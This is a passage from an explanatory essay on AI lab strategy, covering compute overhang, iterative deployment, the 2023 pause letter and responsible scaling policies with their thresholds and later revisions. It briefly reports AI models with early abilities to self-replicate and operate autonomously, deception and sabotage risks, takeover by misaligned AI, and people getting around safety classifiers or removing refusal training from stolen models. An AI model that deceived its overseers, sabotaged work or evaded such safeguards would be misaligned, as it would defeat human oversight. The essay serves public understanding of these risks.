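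Limiting the supply of chips avoids the problem, because unused compute can't accumulate if the chips are never made. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the "time horizon", the length of software task that AI agents complete half the time. In an illustrative forecast from the paper, slower compute growth delays AI that can do month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033. But the model assumes that better methods come from experiments that need compute. The delay would be shorter if AI could improve its own methods without more chips.

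Overhang isn't always harmful. In Gan's earlier model of a single lab, a year's pause at the start of takeoff lowers the risk even if safety research achieves nothing, and by the model's equations it delays the end of takeoff by only about five months. Under the same assumption, Gan found that a pause beginning after month 12.8 raises the risk. OpenAI's argument holds only if fast advances are more dangerous than they are in Gan's model, which is plausible if developers learn mainly by working with one AI model before they build the next.

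### Fewer labs and more valuable time

The outsiders expanded on Altman's remark about coordination. In 2023 there were only a handful of frontier labs, all Western, and most acknowledged that AI could be dangerous. Training took so much compute that it was obvious who was doing it. If development started later, there might be more labs, some in China and some less cautious, and the hardware they needed might be harder to spot.

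They also thought time during takeoff was worth more than time before it. Researchers could experiment on very powerful systems, governments could regulate something they had seen, and ordinary people could get used to living with AI. If an early start costs E years before takeoff and adds L years during it, and one late year is worth v early ones, the trade pays when

$$vL > E$$

In Christiano's example, losing one year now to gain half a year later breaks even if later time is worth twice as much. One reader of the reconstruction thought time during takeoff was worth ten times as much as earlier time for alignment research, so half a year gained then would make up for five years lost.

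Scott Alexander, who had criticised OpenAI's openness in 2015, thought that starting sooner had already taken a lot of time from alignment research. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), he noted that forecasters on Metaculus had moved their date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, which left alignment researchers 8 years instead of 20. He suspected that the forecasters had overreacted, and OpenAI was not responsible for the whole change. But if they were right, and a year of research late in AI development is worth two early ones, takeoff would have to last six years longer to make up for the 12 lost years. If a late year is worth ten early ones, about 14 months would be enough.

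Christiano did not think the trade was still worth making. He believed that AI progress had probably been good on balance until around GPT-3, in 2020, and harmful after that. Before then, safety researchers had little worth studying. An alignment researcher told Alexander that the arguments for acceleration had made sense five years earlier but no longer did. Others told him that they already had plenty of work to do on existing models and would most like to understand those before the next generation came.

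In Gan's model, a later pause also seems only modestly better than an early one, rather than several times better. In the version where month 9 is the best time for a year's pause, pausing then cuts the risk of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for a pause at the start.

### Releasing models step by step

Altman wanted OpenAI to gain experience by releasing successively stronger models. He thought a gradual transition would let people and institutions see the benefits and harms for themselves, adjust the economy and write regulations while the stakes were fairly low. Developers would also learn, and would be less likely to have only one chance to get things right. He wrote that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models, which is close to Legg's "chicken and egg" argument.

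OpenAI calls this iterative deployment, and its 2025 post *How we think about safety and alignment* states it as a principle. The post attributes the company's caution over GPT-2 to its old expectation of a sudden jump to AGI. OpenAI now reasoned that if each system is a little more useful than the last, developers can learn from the current one how to make the next one safe, and deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". It called the release of ChatGPT a "Rorschach test" because people who expected a sudden leap thought it harmful, while people who expected steady progress saw a chance to learn. Brundage, who accused the company of rewriting its history, argued that the gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment, as The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports.

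Alexander accepted gradual release but didn't think OpenAI was practising it. He argued that a lab that wanted society to adapt would release one model, then wait until people had adjusted and researchers had learned what they could before releasing another. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February and was about to announce GPT-4. Alexander said nobody thought society had even partly adapted to any of them. He compared Altman's essay to an oil company's promise to do everything environmentalists ask once climate change becomes a real threat, with no plan to change anything until then.

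In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, objected to any learning by deployment where extinction is possible. It argued that if there is a decent chance that superintelligence will kill everyone, developers should wait until they know how to build it without killing everyone. OpenAI would answer that they can't learn this by waiting. Lessons from weaker models help only if they still apply to a model strong enough to do irreversible harm, and neither side can yet prove whether they will.

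### The forecasters and GPT-4

OpenAI had a chance to apply its reasoning a month after the essay, when it launched GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document released with the model, describes a worry about "acceleration risk". By this OpenAI meant that racing could lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring powerful AI sooner. It gave this as one reason for spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch. (Another version of the passage gives eight months. Preparations had begun in early August 2022, a little over seven months before the release.)

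The company also recruited expert forecasters, chosen for their track records in forecasting competitions. It asked them how changes to the launch, such as its timing, publicity and the way OpenAI sold access, would affect concrete signs of acceleration. They predicted that delaying the launch another six months would reduce acceleration, as would a quieter publicity campaign than GPT-3's.

OpenAI did not wait the extra six months and didn't explain why. It wrote that recent releases had shown the limits of avoiding publicity, especially when a model has new abilities that anyone can use. It was presumably thinking of ChatGPT. A separate analysis concluded that GPT-4 was most likely to affect other countries by increasing demand there for competing products.

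OpenAI called its forecasting methods experimental. It didn't publish how many forecasters took part or how large an effect they expected, so outsiders can't tell whether a six-month delay would have mattered much. No one can check the predictions either, because GPT-4 was launched only once. Still, it is unusual for a company to pay for advice on whether its product will start a race, and even more unusual for it to publish that advice when it didn't follow it.

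The exercise is also hard to reconcile with the February essay. OpenAI listed "accelerated AI timelines" among the harms of racing, weeks after Altman had put short timelines in the safest corner of his table. Both can be right if an early start helps only when labs aren't racing. In that case, OpenAI needed to show that it could have an early start without a race.

### Objections to choosing the early start

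One reader of the outsiders' reconstruction objected that a company can't choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology and a company can mainly bring the start forward. The reader imagined one world where takeoff is fast whatever anyone does and alignment is hard, so acceleration lowers the chance of survival from 1 percent to zero. In a second world, overhangs matter and alignment is merely tricky, so acceleration raises the chance from 5 percent to 50 percent. If the two worlds are equally likely, the chance of survival is 25 percent with acceleration and 3 percent with restraint. The reader therefore preferred acceleration, but nearly all of its advantage comes from the assumed rise to 50 percent, which is the claim in dispute.

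Another problem is that racing uses up existing compute but also brings in more. Suppose takeoff needs a sixteenfold increase in compute. If compute doubles every six months, this last stage takes two years. If excitement over an early product attracts enough money to make compute double every four months, it takes only 16 months, even though the lab has left no chips idle.

Altman later tried to raise money to expand the production of AI chips. Critics asked why someone who feared a compute overhang would do that, and some concluded that the overhang argument had been a rationalisation for what he wanted to do anyway. His plan is partly defensible, because chips that are put to use immediately aren't an overhang. But one of the better reasons to expect a slow takeoff, which Alexander set out on OpenAI's behalf, was that compute grows slowly and visibly, so a lab that has already found the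 easy improvements in its methods must wait for more hardware. That wait would be shorter if Altman succeeds in making hardware plentiful.

A reviewer of Altman's draft, who later published the comments, doubted that releasing weak systems would smooth out the sharp changes to come. The reviewer also thought capabilities were so far ahead of alignment that a pause would leave "many years' worth of alignment work" to do on existing models. Altman left several of the disputed sentences unchanged. His essay contains a partial reply, that safety and capabilities often have to advance together, and he added that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress must increase. The reviewer agreed that the two were connected, but thought researchers could concentrate on understanding current models without building more capable ones.

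Alexander mainly doubted that giving up time early would make the last stage slower. He guessed that OpenAI hoped to build a lead and use it for safety work near the end, or hoped that going faster now would bring an alarming but survivable accident years, rather than months, before superintelligence. But DeepMind had expected to keep a lead, and OpenAI had caught up. Rivals had language models and image generators comparable to OpenAI's within months of its advances. The plan also required racing companies to become careful at the right moment and governments to respond sensibly. If any of them failed, the world would have lost time early without gaining any later.

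Altman had at least said what being careful would involve: outside audits before releases, public standards for when to stop a training run, and perhaps an agreement among the most advanced developers to limit the growth of compute. (That May, he and two colleagues also suggested a cap on yearly progress.) Alexander welcomed these as steps toward real commitments, and asked for clearer conditions for when they would take effect.

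### How the prediction has fared since 2023

AI has arrived gradually enough for people to disagree about whether AGI is already here, as Brockman and Legg did over GPT-6 Astra. In that respect, AI has developed as OpenAI preferred, in a series of steps rather than one leap. There is also little sign that chips are sitting idle. In February 2026 Logan Kilpatrick, who leads Google's AI Studio product, guessed that the gap between compute supply and demand was growing by a single-digit percentage every day, according to PC Gamer's *The compute bottleneck is massively under appreciated says Google AI Studio lead*. He can't have meant that this growth would last long, since even 1 percent a day would multiply the gap 38-fold in a year.

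Chips already in use can still become an overhang if a lab moves them to other work. In Gan's scenario, a lab that stopped serving customers could nearly double its research compute without buying more chips.

If Amodei is right that AI is now speeding up its own development, the slow last stage has not appeared. In 2023 Altman already expected the final stages to go "pretty quickly" even if takeoff began slowly, so his plan depends heavily on developers agreeing to slow down at critical moments. The outsiders were right that the favourable conditions of 2023 wouldn't last. Musk started another lab that year, and the AI Futures Project now measures the leading country's lead in months. Nobody knows whether a later start would have led to a jump in capabilities, but the early start did not produce an agreement to slow down while there were few labs.

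The evidence that developers learn by using their models is stronger. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. Staff who used it in a limited internal trial saw failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, improved the model's alignment, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. The company concluded that the episode reinforced the value of iterative deployment. The episode supports learning from use, but it gives less support to public releases because the trial was internal. OpenAI also paused access until it had addressed the failures, which is closer to the gradualism Alexander had asked for than to the releases of early 2023.

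## The pause letter and the first scaling policies

Grace published her essay on slowing down AI on 22 December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's release. Many people she knew believed that AI might kill everyone. They had spent about fifteen years trying to design a safe superintelligence, but most of them dismissed the idea of slowing down work on the unsafe kind. Grace thought they applied a double standard, because they worked harder when they faced a huge technical obstacle but dropped the subject when the obstacle was political.

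### Grace's reasons for taking a slowdown seriously

Commercial value alone doesn't make a technology unstoppable, though people often assume it does. Grace listed several valuable technologies that people have held back over safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Some useful technologies arrive slowly even when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. AI was harder to hold back than most of these, because companies were already competing to sell it.

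She also doubted that AI development is an arms race. In her simplest game, two players each choose whether to build. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. Grace then supposed that any building might destroy everything, which would cost each player 10 units on top of whatever they had spent. If p is the chance of that, her payoffs give the first player these average results:

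| | Other player stays out | Other player builds |
|---|---|---|
| First player stays out | 0 | −10 |
| First player builds | 9 − 20p | −1 − 10p |

If p is below 45 percent, a player does better by building, whatever the other does. If p is above 90 percent, neither should build. Between those figures, each player does best by copying the other, so if both stay out, neither has a reason to start. Grace worked through the case of 50 percent and stressed that she had made up the payoffs. They treat extinction as a loss only ten times the cost of a research project, and it is surely worse than that. If extinction counted as a loss of 100 units, the lower limit would fall from 45 percent to about 8, but the upper one would stay at 90. A fairly small risk would then be enough to keep both players out if each trusted the other to stay out, but a player who expected the other to build would still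 build.

Even a developer with a reckless rival may do better by not racing. In another of Grace's models, a developer faces a rival that puts everything into capabilities. If the developer does the same, each has an even chance of winning. If it puts everything into safety, it is certain to lose, but half of its safety work carries over to the rival's AI. If an AI built without safety work has a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and safety work reduces this in proportion, then racing leaves the risk at 7 percent whoever wins, while refusing to race cuts it to 3.5 percent. Grace then added some chance that the rival would misuse a safe AI, and found that the developer should still go as slowly as possible. The result depends on the rival using the research, and Grace didn't think her models were very good. She used them to show that the case for racing is much less obvious than people suppose.

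She also didn't think a slowdown needed a world government. People all over the world avoid eating sand without any agreement, she pointed out, because hardly anyone wants to eat it. She argued that if people came to see dangerous AI the same way, most would avoid building it without a treaty. She guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI labs might be enough for a decent slowdown, though she admitted she had little evidence. The history of the labs is evidence against that guess, since Hassabis, Altman and Amodei were all worried about AI before they built their companies.

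Even a short delay seemed valuable to her. One extra year gives the world eight billion person-years, so it could help even if people used only a tiny fraction of that time well. Governments change, and public opinion can change very quickly, as it did in February 2020 at the start of the pandemic. A campaign that won a one-year delay might therefore gain the support it needed to win several more years.

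Rohin Shah of DeepMind objected that slowing down would increase overhangs and so make it easier for a future misaligned AI to take over. He also expected a slowdown to slow careful developers the most. For example, a public campaign might lead to limits on compute for companies that openly aim at AGI and employ safety teams, while companies that dismiss talk of AGI and say they are only building powerful tools might escape them. Finally, he said he had limited time and preferred to spend it on alignment.

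Shah's example is a good objection to a badly aimed rule, but a compute limit on every company would avoid the problem. Grace thought the arguments for going faster could prove right or wrong. She tentatively believed that people should try to slow AI, but she mainly wanted them to think about the question.

### The letter of March 2023

Three months later, thousands of people publicly asked for a slowdown by signing an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published on 22 March, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, starting immediately. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If the labs couldn't arrange this quickly, it called for governments to impose a moratorium.

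During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outsiders would audit them. Other AI research could continue. In an essay the previous month, Altman had written that the most advanced developers might at some point need to limit the growth of compute for new models. The signatories quoted him and replied, "That point is now."

More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter. The Decoder reported that the signers included Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, and three DeepMind researchers.

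None of the three labs agreed to pause. Altman said in April that the letter lacked most of the technical detail about where a pause was needed. He added that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, so it may have done part of what the signatories wanted without agreeing to pause. Google combined its AI groups under Hassabis that month, and by May it was training a new flagship model, Gemini. Anthropic was still raising money to build a much stronger model.

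The proposal also had practical gaps. Fortune (2023) noted that the signatories hadn't explained how anyone would verify a pause. OpenAI had not published how much compute it used to train GPT-4, so another lab couldn't easily tell whether its own next model would be more powerful. The signatories set a minimum length for the pause but no criteria for ending it. Governments began working on standards and possible regulation, as the signatories had hoped, but the labs kept building in the meantime.

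### From "slow down" to "stop if"

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, almost six months after the letter. The policy made test results the basis for deciding when the company had to stop development and when it could resume.

The idea came from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano had founded. Its testing team, ARC Evals, advised Anthropic on the policy and published its own guide a week later. The team soon became a separate organisation, now called METR. According to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a developer should specify what level of AI capabilities it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue without better ones. Altman's 2015 checkpoint proposal had not defined that level.

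A policy of this kind works in five steps.

1. The developer names a dangerous ability, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon.
2. It tests its models for that ability at set intervals, including during training.
3. It makes the tests sensitive enough to give a warning some way before a model becomes dangerous.
4. It lists the safeguards that such a model would need, both to keep thieves from stealing it and to keep customers from misusing it.
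5. If a test gives the warning and the safeguards aren't ready, the developer pauses until they are.

These steps limit how far capabilities can get ahead of safeguards, but a lab whose security improves fast enough never has to slow down. Anthropic saw this as an advantage, because a company that wants to train its next model has a direct incentive to solve the safety problems standing in the way.

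### How Anthropic's first policy worked

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. The policy covered catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

- ASL-1 covers models that obviously can't cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program.
- ASL-2 covers models with early signs of dangerous abilities. A model might give some information about biological weapons that a search engine wouldn't, but too unreliably to be useful. Anthropic put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at this level.
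- ASL-3 covers models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks. It also covers models with an early ability to copy themselves and operate on their own, which Anthropic defined as succeeding at half of a set of test tasks.
- Anthropic left ASL-4 and above undefined, but promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model.

The company promised to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better methods as well as more chips. It also promised to test every three months, because new tools or further training can make a finished model more capable.

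Anthropic aimed for a sixfold safety margin. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model could help someone build a biological weapon once it reached 600 units of effective compute. The tests should then give a warning from 100 units upwards. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model at 99 units, finds nothing, and doesn't test again until 396 units. The tests then give the warning while the model is still about a third below the dangerous level.

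If the true margin were only threefold, the dangerous level would be 300 units, and the same schedule would take the model past it before anyone noticed. The method therefore depends on knowing how large the margin is. A year later, Anthropic reported that in one area it hadn't designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin, because it couldn't predict the margin confidently with its techniques. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

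The testers also have to find out what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who stole the model could remove that training cheaply. The company therefore counted a model as ASL-3 if extra work could bring out the dangerous ability for less than 1 percent of the cost of the original training.

Suppose the model at 396 units gives the warning for biological weapons. Before it can continue training, Anthropic must have security strong enough that criminals and terrorists are unlikely to steal the model, and that even a state could do so only at significant expense. If that security is ready, training continues. If not, training stops while staff work out how dangerous the model is, and there are three possible results:

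- They decide that the test was too sensitive. They write a better one, update the policy and resume training.
- They confirm that the model is close to ASL-3. Training waits until the security is ready.
- They find that the model is already past the threshold. They immediately lock down access to its weights, and senior executives consider deleting it.

As a separate condition for release, world-class experts must try and fail to get seriously harmful help from the model with all its protections running, spending many dozens of hours on each danger. The condition covers use by Anthropic's staff as well as by customers, which makes it stricter than the release rule OpenAI's founders discussed in 2015.

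Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and it would keep selling its existing models during one. The continued revenue would make a pause less costly, but rivals could still overtake its products during a long one.

### Why people who wanted a pause backed thresholds

A promise to stop under certain conditions is likely to cause little delay if the danger is far away. Suppose that building the safeguards would take a year, and that one person sees a 10 percent chance that the next model will need them while another sees a 90 percent chance. An immediate pause would delay development by a year in either case. The first person would expect a conditional pause to delay it by about a month on average, and the second by about eleven months. The first person would probably reject the immediate pause but might accept the conditional one, and the second would get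 most of what they wanted. METR hoped that policies of this kind would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it was too early to worry. It added that this depends on the tests being accurate enough.

Holden Karnofsky, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and had helped ARC Evals with its guide, wanted an immediate pause. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10 and 90 percent if developers built very advanced AI soon. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would stop improving general AI, building the most useful chips and looking for better training methods, possibly for decades. He thought researchers could already learn a huge amount from existing models, and he couldn't rule out that slightly larger ones would be catastrophic. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president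 and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

But Karnofsky feared that campaigning for this would produce only a partial pause. Some countries might stop while researchers moved to others. A ban might cover large training runs but not chips or methods, allowing an overhang to build up. Poorly enforced rules might drive out careful developers and leave the field to less careful ones. He tentatively favoured an American law against training runs larger than the current ones, if it had broad public support and would last until scientists could put a convincing limit on the risk. He tentatively opposed a pause by executive order that the next president would probably cancel. He thought many more people could agree that some conditions would justify a pause, and argue later about which ones.

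Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's scaling policy, thought the campaign for a pause lacked a clear demand. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), he argued that anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should ask labs and governments to write that condition into their policies. He didn't think a permanent stop was realistic yet. He also expected labs to accept strict rules more easily if they applied only to future models, because companies are more willing to give up possible future profits than present ones.

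Hubinger expected the conditions to become much harder to meet. Researchers could already test whether a model was able to do something dangerous if it tried, but they didn't yet know how to test reliably whether it would try. For models that might be able to take over, he wanted developers to prove that they understood the model well enough to rule out deception. If nobody could do that, the labs would have to stop and work on understanding models instead. Under this plan, a threshold policy might lead to a very long pause, but only once models were dangerous enough to require one.

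In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Christiano estimated that very good policies, if carried out well, might cut the risk tenfold. He expected clear signs of dangerous abilities to appear before a catastrophe. He thought a lasting worldwide pause that included chip production would reduce the risk further, but would be costly and politically difficult. He was less sure about a pause in the West alone, which could push development into countries with laxer rules and let better hardware accumulate for later use. He admitted that a tenfold cut could still leave a 1 percent chance of extinction, and that people could reasonably object to calling that "responsible".

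### Vague, self-judged, and no substitute for law

Simeon Campos, who worked on technical standards for AI, compared the new policies with risk management in other dangerous industries. American regulators require nuclear reactor designs to have a yearly chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), Campos objected that Anthropic set no such limit. Anthropic described an ASL-3 model as "unlikely" to survive on its own in the real world, and he pointed out that it matters greatly whether that means 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000. He had asked some forecasters and safety researchers for the yearly chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction, and some gave answers above 1 percent, as high as 5 percent. This was an informal poll of people he knew, so it is weak evidence about the risk, but Anthropic had published no figure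 for comparison. In *Responsible Scaling*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, similarly asked companies to define risk thresholds that others could verify.

The charge of vagueness is fair for risk but less fair for abilities. "Half of a set of test tasks" is a clearer trigger than "more powerful than GPT-4". But Anthropic didn't show that a model that fails those tests is safe. It also postponed the most important definitions. One reader of Hubinger's essay complained that the plan for ASL-4 amounted to asking people to trust the company to work it out later. Another thought that a lab that waits to define a level until it is close to reaching it will look as though it is choosing whatever safeguards it can manage. Anthropic answered that nobody could sensibly specify protections for systems that had never existed.

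Anthropic also judged its own tests. Its staff could decide that a warning had been too sensitive, and its board could approve changes to the policy after consulting the company's trust. Christiano considered board approval much better than nothing but wanted effective independent oversight.

Campos objected most strongly to what he called the "white knight clause". Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, after consulting governments, for instance if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. METR had suggested a broader exception. A developer could keep scaling if it thought its rivals posed an unacceptably high danger and it had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Campos thought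 the exception destroyed the commitment because no company considers itself the villain, so any company could use it.

Without an exception, a company that felt threatened by a reckless rival would probably break its promise anyway, perhaps quietly. An exception that forces it to announce the danger is better. But Campos was right that rivals can't count on a promise that lapses when the race gets close.

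The last dispute was over whether these policies would take the place of regulation. Campos expected companies to push for weak versions and governments to adopt them instead of real regulation. He wanted companies to call them "voluntary safety commitments" and to state that nobody should copy them into law. After complaints like this, ARC Evals edited its guide in October 2023 to make clear that it didn't intend the policies as a substitute for regulation. Karnofsky and Christiano both wrote that regulation was necessary and should be stricter than anything companies would choose for themselves. Campos replied to Karnofsky that thresholds were a good compromise only with people more optimistic than Karnofsky.

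Hubinger thought voluntary policies would make good laws more likely. In his view, governments are good at forcing the last 20 percent of an industry to follow rules that the other 80 percent have already accepted. Later events partly support him. Anthropic (2026) reported that California, New York and the European Union had started requiring developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. But a duty to publish a framework is much weaker than a duty to stop, so Campos's worry about weak versions was also reasonable.

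### Three policies and the Seoul commitments

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The first versions differed in how firmly they required a halt:

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Tests give early warning of the next safety level | A model scores "high" or "critical" for a type of risk | Tests give early warning of a "critical capability level" |
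| Required act | Pause training until security is ready, and don't release until experts fail to get dangerous help | Don't release a model that scores above "medium" after safeguards, and don't develop one further if it scores above "high" | Plan a response. If safeguards aren't ready, hold back the model or take other steps, such as more precise tests |
| Decision-maker | Company leaders, with a Responsible Scaling Officer to check compliance. The board approves changes to the policy | Company leaders, with advice from a Safety Advisory Group. The board can overrule them | Not named |

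OpenAI applied its limits to a model's score after safeguards. Suppose a model can explain how to make a dangerous pathogen, which gives it a "critical" score, but safeguards make it reliably refuse, which lowers the score to "medium". OpenAI could release the model and keep developing it, as long as it also tightened its security. Anthropic's tests for ASL-3 would not count the refusals, because a thief could remove them. OpenAI's approach better measures the danger from ordinary customers, but it relies more on nobody stealing the model.

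In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had a framework at all and found it better than he had expected. But he thought it was vague in several places and that OpenAI had set its "critical" thresholds too high. He also warned that it would work only if the company kept to its spirit and didn't game the measurements.

DeepMind planned to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute, while Anthropic had chosen fourfold. With the sixfold margin from the earlier example, a model tested at 99 units would next be tested at 594, just short of the dangerous level of 600. DeepMind would therefore need a larger margin to get the same protection. It did not expect to have its framework fully in place until early 2025.

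Days after DeepMind published its framework, governments met in Seoul for a summit on AI safety, and 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Musk's xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, as well as the three labs. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, to set thresholds beyond which it would consider a severe risk intolerable, and to explain how it would stay below them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

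Fourteen months after declining to pause, the labs and most of their main rivals had agreed in principle that some test results should make them stop. This reduced one risk of restraint, since a careful lab would no longer be the only one with a reason to hold back. But each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody could punish a company that ignored them. Before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported on its voluntary commitments and described its Safety Advisory Group, whose members come from different parts of the company and evaluate its risk levels, thresholds and safeguards.

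## What happened when models reached the thresholds

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and for the first time applied the safeguards of its third safety level, ASL-3. It applied them as a precaution, because it couldn't rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them. The safeguards were ready on launch day, so the company didn't have to stop. No frontier lab appears ever to have stopped training a model because a threshold in its scaling policy required it.

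### Claude Opus 4 and the rule about doubt

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the edition then in force, set a threshold at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If thorough testing couldn't show that a model fell well short of this threshold, Anthropic had to act as though the model had passed it.

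The system card for Opus 4 describes a trial in which people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average. Those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63 percent, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic estimated that a fivefold improvement would add significant risk, and that 2.8-fold or less would keep the risk acceptable. The result was below the 2.8-fold limit, but each average had a margin of error of 13 points. If the true average for the internet-only group was 20 percent, for example, the ratio would be above 3.

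The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block material that could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from these checks and pays outsiders who find ways around them. It also tightened security so that criminals and other non-state attackers would struggle to steal the model. Anthropic later credited its policy with pushing it to build these protections, and said it had done so at "reasonable costs".

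Anthropic announced no delay to the release. It had published plans for the safeguards seven months earlier, so the policy led it to finish the work before the model arrived, as supporters had hoped. The closest it had come to a delay was in February 2025, when Amodei gave staff almost an extra week to test an earlier model for biological dangers.

OpenAI made a similar decision that July when it launched ChatGPT agent, a model that could carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it treated the model as having "high" capability in biology and applied the stronger safeguards. In Google DeepMind's tests in the spring of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the early-warning level for help with cyberattacks. DeepMind judged that the model was still short of the critical level. It kept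 the model available and planned more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards.

### Thresholds that moved

Anthropic also reached ASL-3 under easier terms than it had set in 2023. The changelog in its policy records these changes:

- In October 2024 it stopped treating an early ability to operate autonomously as a trigger for ASL-3. Reaching that level would now lead to more tests and faster preparation. Anthropic had come to believe that such abilities didn't need the stronger safeguards.
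- In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. It said dangerous abilities don't come grouped in neat levels.
- On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It reasoned that the danger from biological weapons came mainly from large numbers of people getting round the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model anyway.

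Each change has a reasonable explanation, but together they support the critics who expected in 2023 that a lab would settle its definitions late and choose ones it could meet. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had changed the requirements "somewhat when inconvenient".

Anthropic's 2025 policy also set a threshold for AI research. A model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company required ASL-3 security and a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the danger of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Two weeks later it replaced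 the threshold with a much higher one. Crossing the old threshold probably wouldn't have stopped Anthropic, since the security was in place and the sabotage report covered much of the written case, but after the change outsiders could no longer see a model cross it.

### Clauses for rivals who don't follow

By then the labs had also given themselves ways to relax their commitments if a rival took less care. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, rewritten in April 2025, allows it to lower its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", announce the change, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption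 of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, and it attached no conditions like OpenAI's.

Anthropic's exception at first covered only an extreme emergency. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, the company broadened it in the second version of the policy to cover cases where a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards because "the incremental risk from Anthropic would be small". If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

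This reasoning is a problem because every lab can use it at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that five labs each have a poorly guarded model that adds 2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. Each lab can truthfully say that four fifths of the risk would remain if it stopped, but if all five continue for that reason, the risk stays at 10 points. OpenAI's last condition prevents its safeguards from falling below those of the rival it is responding to, but the least careful developer still determines how far the others may relax theirs.

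Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the situation these clauses describe had not yet arisen, but it rewrote its policy that month to prepare for that situation.

### What Anthropic's third version changed

Until then Anthropic had publicly promised that it wouldn't train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, no longer contains that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do:

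| Ability or use | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that neither customers nor thieves become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helps expert teams make new weapons, with damage far beyond COVID-19 | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detecting such threats | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, which probably requires security against theft by states |
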